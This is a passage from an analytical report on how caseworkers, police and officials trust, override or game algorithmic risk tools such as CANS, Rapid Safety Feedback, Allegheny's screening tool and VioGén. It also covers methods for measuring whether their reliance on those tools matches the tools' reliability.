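Caseworkers repeat the assessment every six months. If a child's behaviour improves, the scores fall and so does the payment. Foster parents who take a child to therapy and help him settle can therefore lose money. One supervisor complained that devoted foster parents were getting half as much as others who put in no effort.

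Caseworkers responded by exaggerating children's needs, and new staff learned from experienced ones how to do so without raising suspicion. Caseworkers wanted to keep foster parents from giving up, because good foster homes were scarce and a child who had to move again would probably do worse. Many also thought the basic rate was too low. But some foster parents treated the work as a business. A supervisor described people who had received $1,500 for their last child and now demanded the same for the next one, whatever that child's needs.

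Sometimes the algorithm did not account for something staff knew was coming. One child became severely ill every year around the holidays, and a foster parent had to quit work to provide full-time care. CANS covered only behaviour from the previous 30 days, so staff raised the scores in advance.

Staff also changed scores because there weren't enough places. The algorithm might recommend a residential care centre for a child with severe needs, but most centres had few openings. Staff then sent the child to a group home or foster home that wasn't equipped for him and changed the scores, which made the placement look appropriate.

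Saxena and Guha call this "repair work", meaning the extra labour staff do to get a workable decision out of a system that doesn't fit their circumstances. They stress that staff did it to make the algorithm work for clients. That description fits the caseworker who planned for the holidays much better than the one who gave in to a demand for $1,500. The practice also harmed children. Their scores no longer reflected their real mental health needs, and some were sent to services they didn't need.

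CANS results were unusually easy to alter because they depended on caseworkers' answers. Allegheny's tool draws mostly on linked government records, so a screener who dislikes the score can change fewer of the inputs and is more likely to disregard it.

### Threats to judgement and jobs

Some objections come from workers' professional training. The Wisconsin agency taught its staff to ask what trauma lay behind a child's behaviour, but CANS recorded only the behaviour. Sixteen of the 20 people interviewed said the algorithm had harmed social work practice because it did not account for trauma.

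A clinical therapist at the agency said that children often behave worse when they start therapy, because they are facing painful experiences for the first time. She thought this could be a sign of progress, but anyone comparing two CANS scores would conclude that the child was getting worse. She objected to basing decisions on whether a score had gone up or down, though not to using CANS as a structured way of talking about a child.

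The agency could check her claim about how children respond to treatment by following their scores through the first year of therapy, so it should not dismiss the claim as a profession guarding its territory. The objection "The computer can't know my clients as I do" is much harder to check and deserves less weight until the worker says what the computer has missed.

There is less evidence about fear for jobs. Farley and colleagues don't list job losses among the barriers, and the Wisconsin agency was permanently understaffed, with most case managers leaving within two years. The fear may well be stronger where managers present a tool as a way to save on staff. Unions often combine it with the concern that software will replace professional judgement, since an employer who thinks software can replace a nurse's judgement may also decide that it needs fewer nurses.

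### Illinois drops Rapid Safety Feedback

In December 2017 the Illinois Department of Children and Family Services ended a $366,000 program called Rapid Safety Feedback. The system came from Eckerd Connects, a Florida non-profit, and its commercial partner, Mindshare Technology. It gave children named in abuse reports to the state's hotline a score from 1 to 100. The department said publicly that the score rated their risk of being killed or severely injured in the next two years.

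Caseworkers were "alarmed and overwhelmed" by the alerts, according to a Chicago Tribune investigation excerpted in *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program* (Miller, 2017). The alerts put the probability of death or injury at 90 percent or more for over 4,100 children, and at 100 percent for 369 of them, all under the age of nine.

The system gave no high-risk score to Semaj Crosby, a 17-month-old who died in April 2017 after at least ten abuse investigations. It also missed Itachi Boyle, who died a month later at 22 months old, after eight investigations. The department's director, Beverly Walker, said the program "didn't seem to be predicting much".

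Read literally, the alerts were absurd, because if 4,100 children each had at least a 90 percent chance of death or severe injury within two years, Illinois should have expected at least 3,690 such cases. Eckerd Connects replied that the scores measured how closely a child's case resembled past cases that had ended in death or serious harm, and had never been probabilities. The company admitted that the wording on the department's screens was confusing. It also pointed out that 4,100 was less than 3 percent of the more than 150,000 cases it had analysed over two years.

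That defence of the model is reasonable, but it also shows how badly the results were presented to caseworkers. A list of the 3 percent of cases that most resemble past tragedies could help an agency decide which files to review first. A message that a particular child will certainly die or suffer severe injury is useless for that purpose, because staff would have to treat every child on the list as an emergency.

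The underlying data were also poor. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the Tribune had found numerous data-entry errors in two of the cases the system missed. The program also failed to link many children's investigations to those of their siblings or of other adults in the home. *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (Route Fifty, 2017) reports that state rules also required the department to erase allegations it had judged unfounded. The model could therefore have very little data on a child with a long history with the department.

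Eckerd said the scores should have gone to experienced staff trained on the model, who could review a case with the caseworker. In Illinois, the scores went to frontline caseworkers without that training.

There is strong evidence that the alerts were unusable, but weaker evidence that the model was worthless. Any tool that predicts rare events will miss some of them, so two terrible misses don't show how well it worked overall. We would need to know how many of the children who died or were severely injured had high scores, and the press reports don't include this number. Walker said the program wasn't predicting any of the bad cases, but neither she nor Eckerd published figures that would let outsiders check.

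The cancellation also had a political side. Walker's predecessor, George Sheldon, had awarded the contract without competitive bidding and had resigned that summer amid controversy over contracts for his associates. The Chronicle of Social Change listed three apparent reasons for the cancellation: the no-bid contract, the flood of alerts and the missed deaths. The director cancelled the program, and the reports don't say that caseworkers asked her to.

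Illinois dropped the predictive analytics program but kept Eckerd's training in case analysis. The department still wanted help deciding which cases to look at first, and it now relied on staff who read the files. According to Sunshine State News' *Illinois Dumps George Sheldon's 'Failed' Predictive Analytics Program* (2017), 15 staff and three supervisors were using the training to review about 2,700 families and identify those at highest risk.

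### Is refusal just resistance to technology?

The Wisconsin caseworkers who manipulated CANS mostly appreciated another tool called 7ei, short for "seven essential ingredients", so a general dislike of technology doesn't explain their objections to CANS. Teams use 7ei to score a case in seven areas, such as a child's relationships and ability to regulate emotions, and supervisors watch how the scores change. Fifteen of the 20 people interviewed said that every decision began with it.

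The agency had built 7ei around the approach to trauma that its staff already used. Teams discussed the scores in meetings, so nobody had to accept a number without hearing the reasoning behind it. The agency also didn't use the tool to set anyone's pay, which removed the main reason to cheat.

This comparison is good evidence that staff don't dislike technology in general, but it isn't evidence that 7ei is the better tool. Saxena and Guha recorded what staff thought of it but didn't measure whether children did better. Staff may also prefer 7ei because it is built on their own principles and so probably seldom conflicts with their judgment. 7ei is closer to a structured discussion than to a forecast, so people who like it might still reject a risk model.

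The Douglas County transcripts also contained no principled resistance. Caseworkers there raised a correct objection only when they disliked a score, so an objection can be sound and still not be the real reason staff ignore a tool. Managers should fix the fault anyway, since that is also the best way to find out whether the objection was sincere. If it was, staff should begin to use the tool more.

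### When refusing a tool helps the client

A refusal protects a client when the worker knows something important that the tool doesn't, or when the output would lead to action that nobody can justify. The Wisconsin child who fell ill every winter needed more support than CANS would have provided. In the OneView case, holding back spared the family an unexplained call from social services, but they may also have missed early help they would have welcomed, and neither they nor the social worker would ever find out.

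Clients are harmed when workers set a tool aside and make a worse decision without it. Decisions at Allegheny County's child welfare hotline before it had a tool show how bad unaided judgment can be. According to the New York Times article *Can an Algorithm* (2018), two researchers behind the tool found that screeners had sent 48 percent of the lowest-risk families for investigation and closed the reports on 27 percent of the highest-risk ones. Between 2010 and 2014, the hotline took 18 calls about children who later died or suffered grave injuries from maltreatment by their parents, and staff screened out eight of those calls.

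The first two figures depend on the researchers' model ranking risk correctly, which is one of the things sceptical staff dispute. The eight calls don't depend on the model. They give reason to doubt that a family is safe once a worker has rejected the score and relied on her own judgement, though they don't prove that the tool would have flagged those children.

How a worker refuses also matters. A caseworker who inflates a child's scores may get that child the right support, but this doesn't change the formula or alert the state that the formula is failing. The next child who falls ill every winter will get the right support only if another caseworker is willing to falsify the form.

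## Why staff follow tools they do not trust

Wisconsin's caseworkers could work around a formula they disliked by changing the data they entered. When a tool draws on government records, a worker who disagrees usually has to override it openly, and an agency can make that unpleasant without ordering anyone to follow the tool. Managers can count overrides, demand written reasons only from people who disagree, require a supervisor's approval, or set time targets too tight for staff to challenge the tool. They can also blame the worker who overrode it if someone is later harmed. These practices can make staff rely on a tool more without giving them any reason to trust it.

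### Monthly reviews in Allegheny County

Allegheny's screeners and supervisors told Kawakami and colleagues that an internal analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the "mandatory" label. Some had attended these meetings and others had only heard about them. They didn't know whether the team had an acceptable rate in mind, but believed they had overridden the label too often in some months. One supervisor said "someone's watching" to make sure most high-risk reports were investigated.

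Some staff said they sometimes went along with the tool against their own judgement. In a typical case described by one supervisor, the allegation is minor and nothing suggests the child is unsafe, but the family's records trigger the high-risk protocol. The screener asks whether she has to send the case for investigation. The supervisor talks it through with her, "because you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

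Caseworkers then have to investigate these families, and some had complained to one of the supervisors. The supervisor found their complaints hard to answer because caseworkers never see the score. The same supervisor closed a report with a score of 13, which triggered no protocol, partly to avoid adding to caseworkers' workload. One screener thought the county would need at least 50 percent more caseworkers if staff always did what the tool recommended.

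These are perceptions from 13 interviews. They are good evidence that some staff felt watched, and a worker who believes in a limit may keep to it even if it doesn't exist. The interviews don't show that the county had set a limit, or how many families it investigated as a result. Any limit in the tool's first years was loose, because staff closed 39 percent of "mandatory" reports up to November 2018. By the time of the interviews, nearly three years later, staff believed they disagreed with the tool less often than they used to, partly because they had given up on anyone acting on their feedback.

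### When accepting takes less work

In Allegheny, staff have to write an explanation when they override the high-risk protocol but not when they follow it. The tool's designers wanted this step to slow people down and make them think. Staff found it tedious, and Kawakami and colleagues suggest that some may have followed the tool to avoid writing an explanation.

Britain's Home Office has a similar rule for Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a tool that recommends which immigration case an official should deal with next and what action to consider. The campaign group Privacy International obtained internal documents about it after a year of freedom of information requests. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an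 acceptance. The group argues that harsh targets and backlogs will encourage officials to rubber-stamp the tool's recommendations.

The demand for an explanation clearly favours accepting. The difference in time limits is harder to interpret, because it gives officials more time to turn a rejection into an acceptance but also makes rejecting less risky, since they can reverse a rejection if they change their minds.

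The *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024) from the ICO, Britain's information regulator, records what the Home Office said during a dispute over how much of this material it could keep secret. The department said it had no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encouraged staff to reject unsuitable ones. It added that accepting a recommendation has no effect until the official enters the action in a separate system. The regulator accepted this explanation and pointed to the user guides as support. The guides show what the department tells officials to do, but checking whether officials rubber-stamp recommendations would require data on how many they reject and how long they spend on each. In August 2025 Privacy International filed its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* with the same regulator, this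 time over the processing of migrants' data.

Workload targets can push staff to accept a tool's recommendations even when their department has no acceptance target. To take a made-up example, suppose an official has to clear 80 recommendations in a seven-hour day, and that accepting one takes five minutes and rejecting one takes ten. Accepting all 80 would take 400 of the official's 420 minutes, which leaves time for only four rejections. The official would therefore have to accept at least 95 percent of the recommendations, even if they thought a quarter were wrong.

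A rule that a supervisor must approve every override gives workers another reason not to override, because they have to persuade somebody who may also feel watched. But the rule can also make overriding easier, since a screener whose supervisor approved the decision won't have to defend it alone.

### Who takes the blame

Fear of blame can have a stronger effect than paperwork. Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, argues that this fear leads Spanish officials to obey risk tools. If an official grants a prisoner temporary leave against the tool's advice and the prisoner commits a crime, the official takes the blame alone for ignoring an official calculation. Had the official followed the tool, people would blame a faulty protocol or ordinary statistical error. The EU's AI Act says that people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to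 disregard its output, but he thinks this does little good unless their employer protects those who disagree. His argument is legal and sociological, and he doesn't compare what happened to officials who overrode a tool with what happened to those who followed it.

An example with invented numbers shows how staff could have an incentive to follow a tool they do not trust. Suppose a hospital ward has one monitored bed left. A tool recommends giving it to one patient, but the nurse thinks another is sicker. The patient left without the bed has a 5 percent chance of coming to harm if she follows the tool and a 2 percent chance if she overrides it. But she expects far more blame for harm after an override, and overriding also means paperwork.

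| Nurse's choice | Chance of harm | Blame if harm follows | Expected blame | Paperwork | Total cost to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | 2% | 100 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Follow | 5% | 20 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The nurse is personally better off following the tool's recommendation, although doing so makes harm two and a half times as likely. She doesn't need to trust the tool to follow it, and she believes its recommendation is the worse option.

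Dropping the paperwork wouldn't change her choice, because the burden of overriding would still be 2. Reducing the blame for a failed override to 20 wouldn't change it either, because the burden of overriding would then be 1.4, still more than that of following. If she expected blame of 100 for a mistake whether she followed the tool or overrode it, the burden would be 5 for following and 3 for overriding, so she would override.

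The table leaves out the nurse's conscience. Suppose that harm to a patient adds another 70 units to her loss, whoever gets the blame. Her expected loss is then 4.4 if she overrides the tool and 4.5 if she follows it, so she narrowly prefers to override. Most nurses care a great deal about their patients, so an agency's incentives won't always determine whether they follow the tool.

In child protection, fear of blame gives screeners a strong reason to follow high scores and much less reason to follow low ones. A screener who closes a high-scoring report may have to answer for it if the child dies, whereas an unnecessary investigation is hard on the family but rarely makes the news.

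Following a tool may not protect workers from blame as well as they hope. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system they barely controlled goes wrong. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the person protects the technology by taking the blame.

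Martínez Cristóbal similarly argues that human oversight puts all the legal responsibility on a worker who has become a passive approver. This is hard to reconcile with his other claim, that people excuse workers who follow the tool. Perhaps colleagues excuse them but courts don't. Catalonia's prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend, and judges there regard the prison administration as the decision-maker, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. In the nurse's case, the blame for following would have to rise from 20 to more than 60 before overriding exposed the nurse to less blame.

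### The case for making overrides harder

Requiring staff to write down their reason for an override can stop a careless one. An Allegheny screener who wrongly blamed a high score on the number of children in the family might check that belief if she had to write it down. If she didn't check, a colleague who knew the model could read her reason and correct her.

The explanations can also protect a worker if a decision turns out badly, by showing that she considered the score and had a reason to depart from it. Together, they can reveal a fault in the tool. If half of them concern 15-year-olds who miss school, for example, the agency knows that its high-risk protocol fits those cases badly. But somebody has to read them, and Allegheny's staff doubted that anyone made much use of theirs.

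An agency that asks for reasons only when staff disagree also can't tell whether those who accepted a recommendation gave it any thought. It could also ask for reasons in a random sample of accepted cases. In an office that overrides five recommendations in every 100, adding five accepted cases would double the writing, but it would give staff a reason to think before accepting as well as before overriding.

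The right amount of friction depends on what the override does. A supervisor who wants to close a high-scoring report about a toddler should have to explain why, because a mistake could be fatal. The same demand is much harder to justify when a worker overrides a low score to look more closely at a family, unless investigators are so short of time that another child would have to wait.

### What acceptance figures show about trust

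Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported abuse by a partner or former partner will be abused again. Her protection depends on the result, and officers can raise the risk level by hand if they think it is too low. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) cites a 2014 study that found officers kept the automatic result in 95 percent of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit, gives the same figure. The audit relied on limited data, according to The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022). The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that officials in 2024 again put acceptance at about 95 percent. Officers' behaviour may have stayed the same for ten years, or people may be repeating an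 old figure.

The figure for RisCanvi is less reliable. Around 2021, a Catalan justice official told AlgorithmWatch that the tool's result matched the decision of the staff who validate it "in 95% of cases, if not more". But the head of Eticas told Euronews (2024) that nobody was measuring how staff handled RisCanvi's suggestions, so the official may have been estimating. An audit also found that frontline staff were confused about how the tool determines risk levels, so if they agree with it that often, it probably isn't because they understand how it works.

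Officers' 95 percent agreement with VioGén does not show that police are leaving the decision to an algorithm, although Eticas concludes that it does. Like Allegheny's screeners, officers might often have reached the same result without the tool. If they would have agreed with VioGén about 95 women in 100 anyway, the score may have changed nothing, but if they would have agreed about only 60, it changed the result for at least 35. With RisCanvi, some agreement is likely from the start, because the professionals who interview the inmates also enter the answers the program uses to calculate risk.

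Accepting most scores may also be reasonable. About 92 percent of the women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk have not reported being harmed again. Fear of blame is a poor explanation for the high acceptance rate here, because an officer worried about blame would have a reason to raise the risk level. We can't tell from the acceptance rate alone whether officers agree with the score, lack the time to question it, or know that they can't protect more women.

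Comparing override rates between agencies is risky too. Allegheny's staff overrode 39 percent of "mandatory" labels, about eight times the rate for VioGén. But Allegheny's figure covers only the highest-scoring reports, while VioGén's covers women at every level of risk, so the gap does not measure how much Spanish police trust their tool compared with Allegheny's staff.

An acceptance rate limits how many of a tool's errors staff can have corrected. Police change only 5 percent of VioGén scores, so the rest stand whether or not they are right. About 14 percent of the women rated at low risk later reported being harmed again. A judicial review of 98 killings found that VioGén had rated 55 of the victims at negligible or low risk. The officers may have agreed with those ratings, and some women rated at low risk will come to harm even if the ratings are sound. But anyone who defends the system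 by saying that police catch its mistakes has to explain how they do so while changing so few scores.

An agency can learn more about trust from changes in the override rate, particularly when it changes one rule and leaves everything else alone. If a hotline stopped asking for written reasons and overrides doubled the next month, with a similar mix of cases, staff had probably been accepting some scores to avoid the paperwork. The agency would still have to ask staff anonymously why they accepted the remaining scores, because a worker who follows a tool to avoid trouble is unlikely to tell her manager.

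## How to measure whether trust matches reliability

An agency can learn from anonymous answers that staff follow a tool to avoid trouble, but not whether they should trust it more than they do. To find that out, the agency has to compare staff decisions with the right answers, case by case. The figures that are easiest to collect don't allow this comparison.

### What surveys, logins and override counts leave out

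Questionnaires ask people how much they trust or rely on a tool, but the answers are only loosely related to what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system followed its advice more often (r = 0.425), though their answers accounted for only about 18 percent of the variation in how often they did so.

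Trust scores can also stay the same while behaviour changes. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people recruited online to spot fake hotel reviews with advice from an AI system. About half of them also saw which words had influenced the advice. Average trust was 4.40 out of 7 in this group and 4.45 in the other. Yet when people had first answered wrongly and the AI was right, those who saw the highlighted words switched to the right answer 39 percent of the time, against 30 percent for the rest. (The difference was borderline, at p = 0.05.)

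Surveys are more useful when the agency can check the answers. It could ask staff, "Of the last 100 high scores for families with thin files, how many do you think were right?" It could then ask the same question about families with long files and compare each answer with the true figure.

Login counts are an even weaker measure of trust. If staff have to run the tool on every report, logins will cover close to 100 percent of reports whatever they think of the tool. Douglas County's teams opened the scores but almost never changed a decision.

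An override rate describes decisions but doesn't show whether they were right, and it counts cases where the worker would have agreed with the tool anyway. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) avoids the second problem by using the "switch fraction", the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the tool's answer. However, switching to a wrong answer raises the fraction just as much as switching to a right one.

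Some researchers still measure trust in a tool by how often people agree with it. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, do so openly because they think there is no definitive way to measure what people privately believe about a tool. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers use the same count of agreements to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, which are different things. Using agreement to measure trust probably does less harm in an online experiment than at a hotline, where some staff follow a tool they distrust.

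### Recording the worker's own decision first

A better method comes from psychologists' research on how people use advice:

1. The worker studies the case and records a decision without seeing the tool's output.
2. The software shows the output.
3. The worker records a final decision.

Schemmer and colleagues set aside the cases where the worker's first decision matches the output, since agreement alone doesn't show reliance, and calculate two rates from the disagreements:

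- The corrected share covers cases where the worker was first wrong and the tool was right. It is the percentage in which she switched to the right answer. (Their term is "relative AI reliance".)
- The held share covers cases where the worker was first right and the tool was wrong. It is the percentage in which she kept the right answer. (Their term is "relative self-reliance".)

Someone who always follows the tool has a corrected share of 100 percent and a held share of 0, while someone who always ignores it has the reverse.

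Laboratory researchers now use this method widely. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and 20 of them recorded a first decision. But 20 of the 22 tested lay people or online crowd workers, so they are weak evidence about experienced caseworkers. Douglas County could have used the method with little extra work, since its teams already discussed each report before opening the score.

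### Two teams with the same accuracy

Suppose two teams each handle the same 200 yes-or-no cases and make the same first decisions. When the tool agrees with them, they keep their answer.

| Who was right at first | Cases | Team A right in the end | Team B right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both worker and tool | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Only the tool | 50 | 40 | 25 |
| Only the worker | 30 | 12 | 27 |
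| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 162 | 162 |

Both teams finish with 81 percent of cases right. Team A has a corrected share of 80 percent and a held share of 40 percent, while Team B has a corrected share of 50 percent and a held share of 90 percent. Team A overrides the tool in 22 of the 80 disagreements (27.5 percent) and Team B in 52 (65 percent).

Each team would have got 140 cases right without the tool and 160 by always following it, so their deliberation added only two right answers beyond the 160. A team that always chose correctly between its own answer and the tool's would have got 190 right.

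A manager who looked only at accuracy would think the teams were the same, and one who looked only at how often they overrode the tool couldn't tell whether either team had a problem. The two rates show that Team A needs help noticing the tool's mistakes, and Team B needs help noticing its own. Telling everyone to trust the tool more might help Team B, but it would push Team A towards following it blindly.

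Leaving out the first decision would also make Team B look better than it was. The team accepted 135 of the tool's 160 right answers, or 84 percent, but it had already reached 110 of those answers on its own.

Estimating these rates precisely takes many cases, though. Team A's held share is based on only 30 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 58 percent. A single screener might need months to collect enough disagreements for a useful estimate.

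Combining the two rates into one score can hide a failure. In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) experiment, explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. But people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7 percent of the time) than without them (40.0 percent).

### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

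*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two ways people lose accuracy: following the tool too often or too seldom, and following it at a sensible rate but in the wrong cases. The baseline is the better of two simple policies, always following the tool or always keeping the first decision. In the example, the baseline gives 160 right answers and the best possible choice of when to follow the tool gives 190, so good judgement can add at most 30.

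With perfect selection, Team A would have followed the tool only in the 50 of 80 disagreements where it was right. Team A followed it in 58. If it had chosen those 58 as well as possible, it would have accepted all 50 right answers and 8 wrong ones, and finished with 182 correct answers. It therefore lost 8 answers by following the tool too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and another 20 by following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss.

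| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which it followed the tool | 58 | 28 |
| Best possible result at that rate | 182 | 168 |
| Reliance loss, as a share of the possible 30 | 8 (27%) | 22 (73%) |
| Discrimination loss, as a share of the possible 30 | 20 (67%) | 6 (20%) |

Team A would gain little from a general warning to be more sceptical. It needs to know which outputs to doubt.

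Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment with questions from an American law school admissions test. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the reduction came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions.

The method can also weight some errors more heavily than others. The two teams tie only if every mistake matters equally, and a hotline would probably treat missing a child in danger as worse than opening an unnecessary investigation.

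A target of 190 is too demanding because it assumes hindsight. Some of a tool's errors are random as far as the worker can tell, so no amount of care would reveal them. Guo and colleagues use an ideal decision-maker who knows only what was available at the time, and they estimate upper and lower limits on how well that person could do.

The corrected and held shares have the same weakness. Suppose a tool is right nine times in ten on a certain kind of case. A nurse who follows it when it is wrong has made a reasonable choice, but her held share falls if her first answer was right.

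Asking for a first decision may also change the behaviour the agency wants to measure. In another experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's followed the AI at a rate closer to the ideal, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. A hotline that records first decisions only during a test period might therefore overestimate how well staff use the tool in ordinary practice.

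Staff could also game the measure. Screeners already guess scores, and one who expects a high score could record "investigate" as her first decision to avoid an awkward disagreement. She would have less reason to do this if managers kept the results out of performance reviews.

### When nobody learns who was right

All these calculations require knowing the right answer, and frontline agencies often don't have it. One reason is the selective labels problem, in which the worker's decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome.

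D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting this problem while advising a company that made small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when a loan officer approved a loan that the AI would have refused, but not when the officer refused a loan that the AI would have approved, because there was no loan to repay. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in bail decisions and wherever else officials screen people in or out.

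At a child protection hotline, the problem affects disagreements like this:

| First decision and tool's output | Worker keeps her decision | Worker switches |
|---|---|---|
| Worker would close, tool favours investigation | Closed, outcome mostly unknown | Investigated, outcome known |
| Worker would investigate, tool favours closing | Investigated, outcome known | Closed, outcome mostly unknown |

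This can make the two rates meaningless. When the worker wants to close a report but the tool marks it for investigation, the agency learns which of them was right only if she switches. Its records for these reports would therefore show a corrected share of 100 percent and a held share of 0, however good her judgement was.

The agency can't assume that closed reports would have turned out like investigated ones with similar records. A screener may have closed a report because the caller told her something reassuring that isn't in any database. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), such unrecorded information makes the problem worse, and researchers can determine only part of the answer without further assumptions.

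The tool's own reliability is uncertain for the same reason. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on observed outcomes estimates how often an event happens among the people staff chose to act on. That rate can differ from the rate among everyone.

Other outcomes become known too late to be useful. Allegheny County replaced the first version of its tool after 27 months. That version made two-year forecasts, so staff could not have learned whether most of them were right until after it was replaced.

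The decision can also change the outcome. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a treatment programme that improves a patient's health but raises their medical costs. If a tool uses cost as a stand-in for illness, the patient appears to have got worse. Similarly, a high score might prompt an investigation that leads to help and keeps a child at home, and the score would then look like a false alarm.

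### Ways to fill in the missing answers

An agency can ask experienced staff to review a random sample of cases, including closed ones. The reviewers should see what the worker knew at the time but not the score or the final decision, since either could influence them. If the agency recorded first decisions, it can sample only from the disagreements, because agreements don't enter the two rates.

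Case review gives answers in weeks instead of years, but those answers are the reviewers' opinions. Having two or more people review each case separately would at least show where they agree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) uses consistency between experts to help train a tool when outcomes are missing. In simulations based on the hotline problem, this method worked better than the alternatives except in one situation, where it broke down. Reviewers may also agree because they share a prejudice.

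Another remedy is to decide at random which cases staff handle with the tool. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) sets out this design for situations where a human must make the final decision. Suppose a hotline shows staff the score for a random 1,000 of its 2,000 reports. Staff investigate 400 reports in each half, and find 150 children who need protection in the half with scores and 120 in the half without. Because the split is random, both halves should contain about the same number of such children, so staff missed about 30 fewer with the score, even though nobody knows how many they missed in total.

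D'Amour points out that this comparison assumes a decision about one case doesn't affect the outcome of another. At a busy hotline it might, if extra investigations delayed help for other families. The design also can't show exactly how well the tool would do alone, because staff closed some of the reports it would have sent for investigation. It doesn't provide the corrected and held shares either, because nobody can observe what the same screener would have decided about the same report without the score.

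Comparing workers can fill some of the remaining gaps. If a hotline assigns calls in turn, its screeners should get similar mixes of reports. If one screener investigates half of her reports and another investigates a third, the first will reveal outcomes for some kinds of report that the second would usually close. D'Amour explains that combining data from two sets of decision-makers can narrow the range of possible answers more than either set alone. But every screener closes some reports, so the combined data still leave a range of possible answers.

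### Cases without a single right answer

Benk and Sokol's larger objection is that calibration assumes someone can tell which outputs were correct. They accept that this assumption holds for well-defined problems, but in many real decisions people are still working out their goals and options. They argue that Guo and colleagues' method works only once these are settled.

This is a serious problem for hotline screening. Two careful reviewers could agree on every fact about a family but disagree about whether the risk justifies an investigation, because they differ on how much intrusion a family should have to accept. Scoring one of them as wrong would count a difference in values as an error.

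The objection is much weaker for a question such as whether a tool applied an eligibility rule correctly, and even a hotline has many clear cases. If two reviewers agreed on the right answer in 60 of 80 cases where staff and the tool disagreed, the agency could calculate the two rates from those 60 and discuss the other 20 with staff. The rates would then leave out the cases where judgement matters most.

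## What overrides do to the quality of decisions

Overrides improve decisions only if workers are right often enough in the cases they override. Suppose a hotline's tool recommends investigating 100 reports, and 60 of them need it. If staff closed 20 of the 100 at random, they would on average be right about 8 and wrong about 12, and correct decisions would fall from 60 to 56. If they were instead right about 14 of the 20, correct decisions would rise to 68.

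If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, staff need to be right in more than half of their overrides for overriding to improve decisions. Usually one mistake is worse than the other. If leaving a child in danger is five times as bad as a needless investigation, staff need to be right about more than five in six of the reports they close against the tool's advice, but only more than one in six of the families they investigate against it.

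Agencies can rarely count right and wrong overrides directly, because nobody follows up most closed reports. Researchers have had to study the question indirectly, and some of the best evidence comes from a software failure.

### The faulty scores in Allegheny County

For more than a year after Allegheny County introduced its tool in August 2016, a fault gave screeners wrong scores for some families. Some database queries returned zero even though the family had matching records. Most scores were still right or nearly right, and the wrong ones were more often too low than too high.

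De-Arteaga and colleagues later compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen, using 11,802 referrals on which staff had a real choice. Staff investigated 66 percent of all cases labelled "mandatory" on the screen, and 57 percent of those that had the label only because of the fault. The rate for correctly labelled cases must therefore have been higher than 66 percent.

The difference was much larger when the fault had made a score too low. These are the cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15:

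| Displayed score | Staff investigated | County opened a case after investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

The last column matters because investigators don't see the score. They found more families in need of services in the group whose risk the tool had understated, which suggests that the screeners had good reason to send those families for investigation.

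Some families should have had the "mandatory" label but were shown with a score more than 12 points too low. Staff were about as likely to investigate them as families who were shown with the label. Staff were less good at discounting scores that were too high, but these scores made little difference to how often they investigated, except in the top band.

Staff may not have noticed any of the errors. A screener who ignored the score and decided from the file alone would also have made decisions that fitted the correct score better than the faulty one, because the correct score summarises the same file. Staff didn't ignore the tool completely. They investigated 58 percent of the cases that would have qualified for the label before the tool arrived, and 71 percent of labelled cases afterwards. But some of that increase may have come from the need to get a supervisor's approval to close a labelled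 case.

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that screeners made up for many wrong scores without knowing that the software was faulty.

De-Arteaga and colleagues' benchmark is also limited because the corrected score is still only a forecast of removal or of another report. If the score was wrong about a family, a worker who rightly departed from it would look mistaken.

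The fault was also unusually easy to work around. The tool had zeros where there should have been records, but screeners could open the records themselves. When a tool has complete data and still misjudges a family, screeners have no correct copy to check. Staff who closed 43 percent of the mislabelled cases therefore may not catch as large a share of a model's ordinary false alarms.

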